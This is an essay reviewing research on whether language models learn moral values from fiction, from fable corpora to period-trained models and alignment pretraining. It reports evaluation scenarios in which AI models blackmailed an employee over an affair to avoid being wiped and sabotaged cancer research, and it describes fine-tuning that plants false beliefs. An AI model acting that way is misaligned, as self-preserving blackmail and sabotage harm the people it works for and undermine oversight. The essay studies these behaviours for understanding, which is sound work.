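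In the 2019 study people agreed with the strip about four times in five on whether an act was proper, but here they could rarely name the principle behind it. Some of the low score is due to overlapping categories, since helping a classmate could count as either cooperation or "assistiveness". But the score also fits the complaint that a story doesn't determine its thesis. If people can't agree on the principle in a single panel about manners, we should expect critics to disagree about *Hamlet*.

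Al Nahian and colleagues began with 900 annotated panels and dropped 128 because the annotators didn't agree with the strip about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some annotators had probably misunderstood the picture. Others may have had good reason to think Gallant was being priggish, and the researchers had no way to tell these cases apart.

### Guessing the moral without the story

In *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, Guan, Liu and Huang (2022) introduced STORAL, a corpus of 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English stories from websites. The stories' morals were already stated, and annotators separated each story from its moral. One story, with the moral "Unity is strength," is about four cows that are safe from lions and tigers as long as they graze together. They quarrel and graze apart, and a tiger and a lion kill them one by one.

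One test in the paper comes close to measuring banality. Guan and colleagues replaced a word in each moral with its opposite, as in "Unity is weakness", and trained BERT to pick the original from the pair. Given the story, BERT was right 79 per cent of the time in English and 83 per cent in Chinese. Without the story, it was still right about 72 per cent of the time in both languages, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore didn't depend on the story, which is consistent with Stolnitz's objection.

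This isn't conclusive evidence of banality, since Guan and colleagues suspected that the automatic word swaps had produced some odd sentences, which BERT could reject for their wording. BERT had also been trained on about a thousand English pairs. In another test, BERT chose a story's moral from five real ones, and without the story it did barely better than chance. Without a story, then, BERT could often identify morals that people accept, but it needed the story to identify which of them applied.

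If the aim is to teach a machine common norms, banality is an advantage. A household robot should learn what everyone takes for granted, and teaching it an original moral insight would be risky. But this makes it harder to explain why the robot should learn from stories, since people also state the norms everyone accepts in advice columns and court judgments, usually more plainly than in fables.

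The morals in STORAL also contradict one another. Guan and colleagues required each moral to fit its story but did not require it to be virtuous, although annotators could reject discriminatory material. One moral is "Little friends may prove great friends", from Aesop's fable of the mouse who frees a lion from a net. Another is "The strong and the weak cannot keep company", from a fable in which an earthenware pot is afraid to float downstream beside a brass one. Each fable supports its own moral because its author invented the events to fit. A third moral is that honesty is always rewarded, which is false, since many whistleblowers have been punished for telling the truth.

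### Moral categories before fine-tuning

These projects are now outdated. A current chatbot can explain the moral of a fable, or why it is wrong to rob a pharmacy, although nobody built it a graph of errands or trained it separately on a comic strip. Developers now pretrain one large model on text of every kind, including fiction, and then fine-tune it. Anthropic has also used specially written stories to train its Claude models. But before fine-tuning begins, a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong.

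In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models, which have been through pretraining only, and the fine-tuned version of each. They took their moral categories from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Yu and colleagues gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each category, such as loyalty, and averaged the numbers. They then subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction that represented the category. Finally, they checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about loyalty lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts did.

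They found such a difference for all five categories in all seven base models. Some of the differences may be small, since the paper shows only that a direction would rank a matching post above a non-matching one more than 55 times in 100, when chance would give 50. But when the researchers pushed a model's numbers along one of these directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire almost always shifted to match. Fine-tuning changed these distinctions but didn't create them. For example, it made care stand out more sharply in one of Meta's Llama models and blurred all five categories in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

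Recognising moral categories is much easier than judging well. A model could distinguish loyalty from fairness perfectly and still side with a loyal accomplice against an honest witness, just as a reader of *Eugene Onegin* can understand honour without knowing whether it is worth dying for. The result also can't show what literature contributed, because these models learned from general text that only partly consists of novels. Researchers would have to compare models trained with and without fiction to find out.

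### Models trained on old text

If models get their moral views from their training text, models trained on older text should have older views. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model that can be used to test this. They tried to train talkie only on text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. Some later text was evidently included, because Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that talkie correctly identified who was American president in 1936.

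In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences with a judgment and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the 12. Talkie's completions described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse" and marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

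The figure of ten out of 12 exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers chose contested topics. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, because in 94 of 300 trials it had commented on the question instead. Talkie is also not a reliable guide to public opinion in 1930. It agreed with the majority on only five of the eight topics for which the researchers had early Gallup polls, all from after 1935.

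Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to a model like talkie doesn't establish what anyone in the past believed, but people seem to treat it as a guide to the past anyway. In the main experiment, 121 people tried to predict talkie's answers. Their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 out of 7 beforehand to 4.66 afterwards. The participants drew conclusions about real people from an invented voice, as readers of a historical novel do.

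Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening, it wrote a harmless birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Luo and colleagues' model would be a better test of what books teach, since almost 98 per cent of its training text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books, but they tested its knowledge and reasoning, not its moral views.

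Pretraining rewards these models for continuing a text as its author did, whatever the author thought, so it doesn't push them to resolve the disagreements in their training data. Stolnitz found it telling that readers keep both *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind*, and a model trained on both does best by learning to imitate each. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests for how well models represent the past, notes that pretraining on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model one coherent point of view.

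Hardly anyone today would agree with talkie about interracial marriage, but training it on more books from before 1931 wouldn't have corrected it if their authors shared the prejudice. Its remark about harmony is a factual claim, which researchers could check by studying real couples. GPT-5.5's answers are more acceptable to modern readers, but we would expect a model trained on modern text and fine-tuned by a modern company to give such answers whether or not they are right.

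A defender of learning from text could reply that a modern collection contains much more than approval and disapproval. It includes the testimony of former slaves, studies of real marriages and centuries of moral argument, which a capable model could use to check what the novels suggest. This is a good reason to train a model on a wide range of text, but the testimony and the studies aren't fiction, and a model trained only on novels would lack them.

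## Up to December 2026: what language models learn from fiction

Searle holds that the author's intention, not anything in the wording, determines whether a paragraph belongs to a news report or a novel. A language model in training has only the wording, so it isn't obvious that training can distinguish telling a story from asserting something.

### Predicting the next word

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, explain next-word prediction with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. An old-fashioned program would calculate the probability that "me" follows "Call" by counting how often it does so in a collection of texts. A modern model estimates the probabilities with a neural network, which can take much more of the earlier text into account. In pretraining, the model receives a penalty for each word, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually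 came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone vouches for the text. A bad guess gets the same penalty in Shanahan's news report as in Murdoch's novel. A model can still learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. For example, the words "he lived in Baker Street" lead to different sentences in a detective story than in a local history.

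Roland and So also measured what novels add to a model's training. They trained two copies of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on a mixture that was one quarter novels. They hid words in novels that neither copy had been trained on. The copy trained partly on novels correctly predicted 66 per cent of the hidden words, and the other predicted 54 per cent. On Wikipedia articles, the copy trained partly on novels did slightly worse overall but better on words such as "you", "she", "could" and "know". When generating sentences, the Wikipedia copy produced election dates and chart positions, while the other mostly produced people talking to each other or thinking about what someone had done.

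So fiction mainly taught this small model how to write characters. That isn't moral knowledge, but it matters because a chatbot also plays a character in conversation.

Larger models learn which characters are invented. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various people and things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real. It probably learned this from sources such as reviews, encyclopedias and interviews with the author, since the novels never mention that Harry is made up.

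Further training easily damaged what the model had learned. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented news articles and company messages about AI systems with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but afterwards the model gave him a 55 per cent chance of being real. Its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Training on made-up things presented as real had apparently made the model worse at telling fact from fiction in general.

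### Warnings that make little difference

A document can say that its claims are false much more plainly than a novel does. *Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, reports on a model fine-tuned on documents that made invented claims, such as that a pop singer won an Olympic sprint, and also warned readers that the claims were false. Before training, the model treated the claims as true 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, it did so 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent when the documents had no warnings. The warnings therefore prevented only about 4 per cent of the increase.

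The model could, however, tell that the claims were false when it read the same documents in its prompt, the text a user gives it before it answers. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar contrast without any warnings. They put false facts in the prompt of a small Qwen model, for example that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Only 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions used the false fact without mentioning where it came from. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always attributed it to the prompt. Models they trained on thousands of documents about one false fact mostly used it as if it were their own knowledge.

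So a model can take something like the fictive stance towards a text in its prompt, since it can use the text's content while keeping track of who is responsible for it. Training on the text doesn't reliably preserve this stance, probably because it makes the model more likely to produce sentences about the singer's victory, and someone who later asks about the race doesn't repeat the warning.

*Negation Neglect* reports the same problem with conduct. Models trained on examples of bad behaviour could pick up the behaviour even though the texts warned against it. This is compatible with the experiments on *Goofus & Gallant*, where BERT learned norms from labelled sentences, because the researchers trained BERT to predict the label. A model trained to continue a whole text learns to produce Goofus's behaviour as well as the verdict on it.

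Correcting a text works better than adding a warning to it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on the false posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The models trained on false posts asserted the arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. The corrected posts replaced the false account with the true one, so the model was never trained to produce the false one. Rapp and colleagues similarly got human readers to rely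 less on errors by having them write the correct version.

Some of the models lost the number 183 but retained the story about arsonists. The experiment was small, with three training runs for each kind of text, and the number of assertions ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across the runs on false posts. But if the pattern is general, it matters for fiction, because readers usually want to remember the gist of a story rather than its details.

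The figure of 88.6 per cent also needs some care, because a model that gives a false answer may not rely on it when making decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95 per cent of the time. The models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a city. The rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training. Accuracy also fell, often because the rule picked a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

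Nutter and colleagues had more success with a tag than *Negation Neglect* reports for warnings. When they put the same short tag at the start of every training document, the model's average probability that well-known fictional things were real fell from 52 per cent to 26. But the tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were supposed to teach. It seems to have kept the documents separate from the rest of what the model knew, rather than taught the model that they were untrue.

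The words "a novel" on a title page might work like the marker or like the warnings. One person who tried variations on *Negation Neglect* reported on an online forum that naming a known fiction writer as the source noticeably reduced the model's belief, while a flat denial did little. This is weak evidence, because the test used a single claim and the experimenter later conceded that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing, or to the model having learned to disbelieve that claim.

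None of this contradicts the claim that fiction asserts nothing, and neither do the experiments on human readers. But the lack of assertion protects a model even less than it protected those readers, who knew they were reading fiction. A model in training may have learned to recognise fiction, but the training procedure adjusts it in the same way whether or not it recognises the text as fiction.

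### Dark stories in the prompt

A model that keeps track of a text's source can still be influenced by the text. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, collected 300 grim narratives, 100 of them adapted from real murders and the rest about everyday cruelty, deceit and invasions of privacy. They put these in the prompts of ten models and gave the models a standard test of moral judgment. Accuracy fell by 12 to 31 per cent on average. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, went from 60 per cent of answers correct to 49 per cent. Narratives in the first person lowered accuracy more than the same events told in the third person.

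The main comparison was with models given no narratives, so some of the decline may come from having pages of irrelevant text before the question. That wouldn't easily explain why narratives using "I" worsened answers more than those using "he", or why stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people worsened answers about vulnerable people the most. One of the larger models barely changed.

These narratives weren't literature, and many had a basis in fact. The experiment also didn't involve training, so the models would have answered as before once the narratives were removed. Still, it suggests that a story can change a model's moral judgments without giving it false information, which resembles Plato's complaint about poetry.

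### Stories written to improve a model

If stories can make a model worse, they may also make it better. Anthropic tried this after a 2025 test in which models, including its own, behaved badly. In the test's invented scenario, a model that handles a company's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

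Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider several explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. They favour the view that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it gave little guidance to a model acting on its own with access to email. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation like this, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with the kind of AI found in its pretraining data. They think it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, where AIs often turn on people.

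In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This supports the idea that how the model behaves depends on which character it is playing. It doesn't show that the bad character came from novels and films, because people also write about dangerous AI in newspapers, forum posts and research papers.

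Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations with better stories. They showed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, to a model that had been through pretraining only, and had that model write stories about an AI that follows the document. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a second model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had the same fine-tuning but no stories.

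Combining stories with other documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, had a larger effect. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, but that reduction can't be credited to fiction, because much of the mixture wasn't fiction. A better indication of fiction's effect is that adding about 12,000 stories to a set of such documents reduced bad behaviour further, to between a third and three quarters of its level with the documents alone. Many of these stories were undramatic, with an AI handling an awkward conversation calmly and without harsh self-criticism.

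Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of fiction from the effect of more text. That would require a comparison with the same amount of extra non-fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes a story work. They suspect that the emphasis on psychological health matters, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

### Reasons and right actions

Kutasov and colleagues used stories because a narrator can describe both what a character does and what the character thinks while deciding. They had already found that reasons mattered in another kind of training data, examples in which an AI faces a temptation similar to the one in the blackmail test.

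Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI always did the right thing reduced misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15. Training on another set, in which the AI also explained its choices in terms of its values, reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, although the AI in them faced no temptation itself and only gave careful advice to people who did.

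Carroll discussed the charge that fiction gives no arguments for its moral claims. That charge doesn't quite fit a story that narrates a character's reasons, since those are a sort of argument. The Claude experiments suggest that including such reasons changes the learner's conduct. But they didn't measure whether the reasons were good, and a character can state bad reasons as fluently as good ones.

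Explanations may also have less of an advantage than these figures suggest. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of a set of rules for a model. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided them into more detailed rules. They trained models on documents about each version and then on examples of good behaviour. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. The advantage of explanations over detailed rules was in stopping models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. In one model, such twisting fell from 20 per cent of cases to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with detailed rules.

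### Good AIs and bad AIs

A more controlled test of how stories about AI affect a model would start before the model has learned anything. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving badly for the other.

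Each model then answered thousands of questions in which an AI has to choose between a good action and a bad one. The table below gives the percentage of bad choices. The researchers had based the invented documents on the questions in the middle column, but not on those in the last column.

| What the model learned from | Questions linked to the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
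| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Good examples evidently had a much larger effect than bad ones. Adding them also helped more than removing the existing discussion of AI, and much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which we wouldn't expect if models simply imitated what they were trained on. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that already has a clear idea of it.

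The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included science fiction and summaries of film plots, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The filter removed both text about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and serious discussions of AI safety. Novels and films may therefore have contributed little to the 45 per cent.

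The documents were all invented, however, even those written as news reports, so a careful inquirer would have had no grounds for concluding from them that AIs behave well. But the model was a predictor, and the documents led it to choose as the AIs in them did. Austen's happy endings are not evidence about real marriages, but a description of how AIs behave can become true if an AI learns from it.

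### When the moral makes no difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

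On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In tests further removed from the documents, the documents' moral mostly made little difference. When the copies chatted with people in difficult situations, the two trained on documents about AIs did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. When the copies carried out tasks on their own, the three did not clearly differ.

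OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to AI conduct, and that this helped more than anything the AIs in the documents did. If so, a cautionary tale would work as well as an inspiring one. This would count against the view that the model learns a story's lesson, since the two sets of stories had opposite lessons. The exception was a version of the blackmail test in which the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved better, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found.

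Values learned from documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships for trading runs. In one set of documents the dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and in another they maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices where both motives led to the same answer. When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time.

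Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training, but that training pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas the 164 examples pushed against the charter.

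In another experiment, Baines and colleagues looked at two of the charter's rules that never came up in fine-tuning. Models learned these rules better from documents with examples of dispatchers following them than from documents that only described such conduct in general terms. This is some support for using stories, since a story shows someone acting in a particular situation, but an example can do that without a plot.

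An informal test of fiction alone was less encouraging. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, generated 40,000 stories, each roughly ten thousand words long, about angelic beings who are always good to people. The stories had settings ranging from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers trained a model on the stories and then told it that it was one of these beings. *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* describes the results as mildly positive, but the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are good and that the model is one of them.

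The report adds that the stories were much too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough to train a model well. Riedl had a similar problem ten years earlier, when he needed stories duller than any people would publish. If this result holds up, the qualities that make fiction worth reading may help little in training, or may even hinder it.

### A source of values or a vehicle for them

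These experiments show that stories can change what a model does. Kutasov and colleagues compared models that differed only in whether they had been trained on stories, and the ones trained on stories behaved better in situations the stories didn't describe. An anti-cognitivist who expected fiction to have no effect because it asserts and proves nothing would be wrong about language models.

But the good values in those stories came from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. A model turned this document into fiction. The constitution's importance is clearest in the conversations in which an AI gives advice. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the model trained on the conversations misbehaved about nineteen times as often.

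Li and colleagues showed how easily the values a model learns can change with the documents it reads. One model read documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by the value of affordable things. Another read documents that explained the same preferences by a love of America. The researchers then trained both models on these preferences, using the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The researchers had chosen both values, and neither set of documents gave the model evidence that its value was right.

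This suggests that the stories conveyed values but were not a source of moral knowledge. That is an inference from how the researchers made their data, and none of these experiments was designed to test it. If it is right, the objection about warrant applies to models much as it does to human readers. The same method could have produced fluent stories in which a noble AI blackmails Kyle for the good of the nation, and nothing in the training would have shown that those stories were worse.

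Fiction can deliver knowledge even if it is only a vehicle, as a school textbook does. If a belief is warranted because a reliable process produced it, that process can include stories. Its reliability here depends on how good the constitution is and how faithfully the stories express it. On this view, a model might learn moral truths through fiction, but the credit would belong mainly to the people who wrote the constitution, and anyone who doubted a lesson would have to ask them to justify it.

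The other is that a constitution doesn't settle what to do in every scene. The model that wrote the stories had to work out how an honest AI would break bad news, or how a patient one would answer an insult. It must have drawn on its pretraining to do this, and that probably included many novels, so some of the moral detail in the stories may have come from earlier fiction. The experiments can't separate this detail from what the constitution supplied.

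The charge of banality also looks different for language models, which could already state that blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues quote one that wrote that using Kyle's affair against him "could be considered blackmail", called the matter an ethical grey area, and decided to go ahead anyway. It resembled the man in Gibson's street accident, who would agree that someone should call an ambulance but walks away. Training on stories and reasons seems to have helped models act on the platitude.

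It is much less certain whether this amounts to what Gibson calls acknowledgment, because a model may simply have learned to play a better character. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

Researchers also chose the morals in advance for all the stories they wrote for these experiments. Testing whether fiction can be a source of values would take a different experiment. Researchers could train one model on novels by people who were working out what they thought as they wrote, and a second on essays that state the conclusions critics have drawn from those novels. If the first model then behaved better, the novels would have contributed something that the stated lessons left out. The researchers would still need their own grounds for calling its behaviour better.
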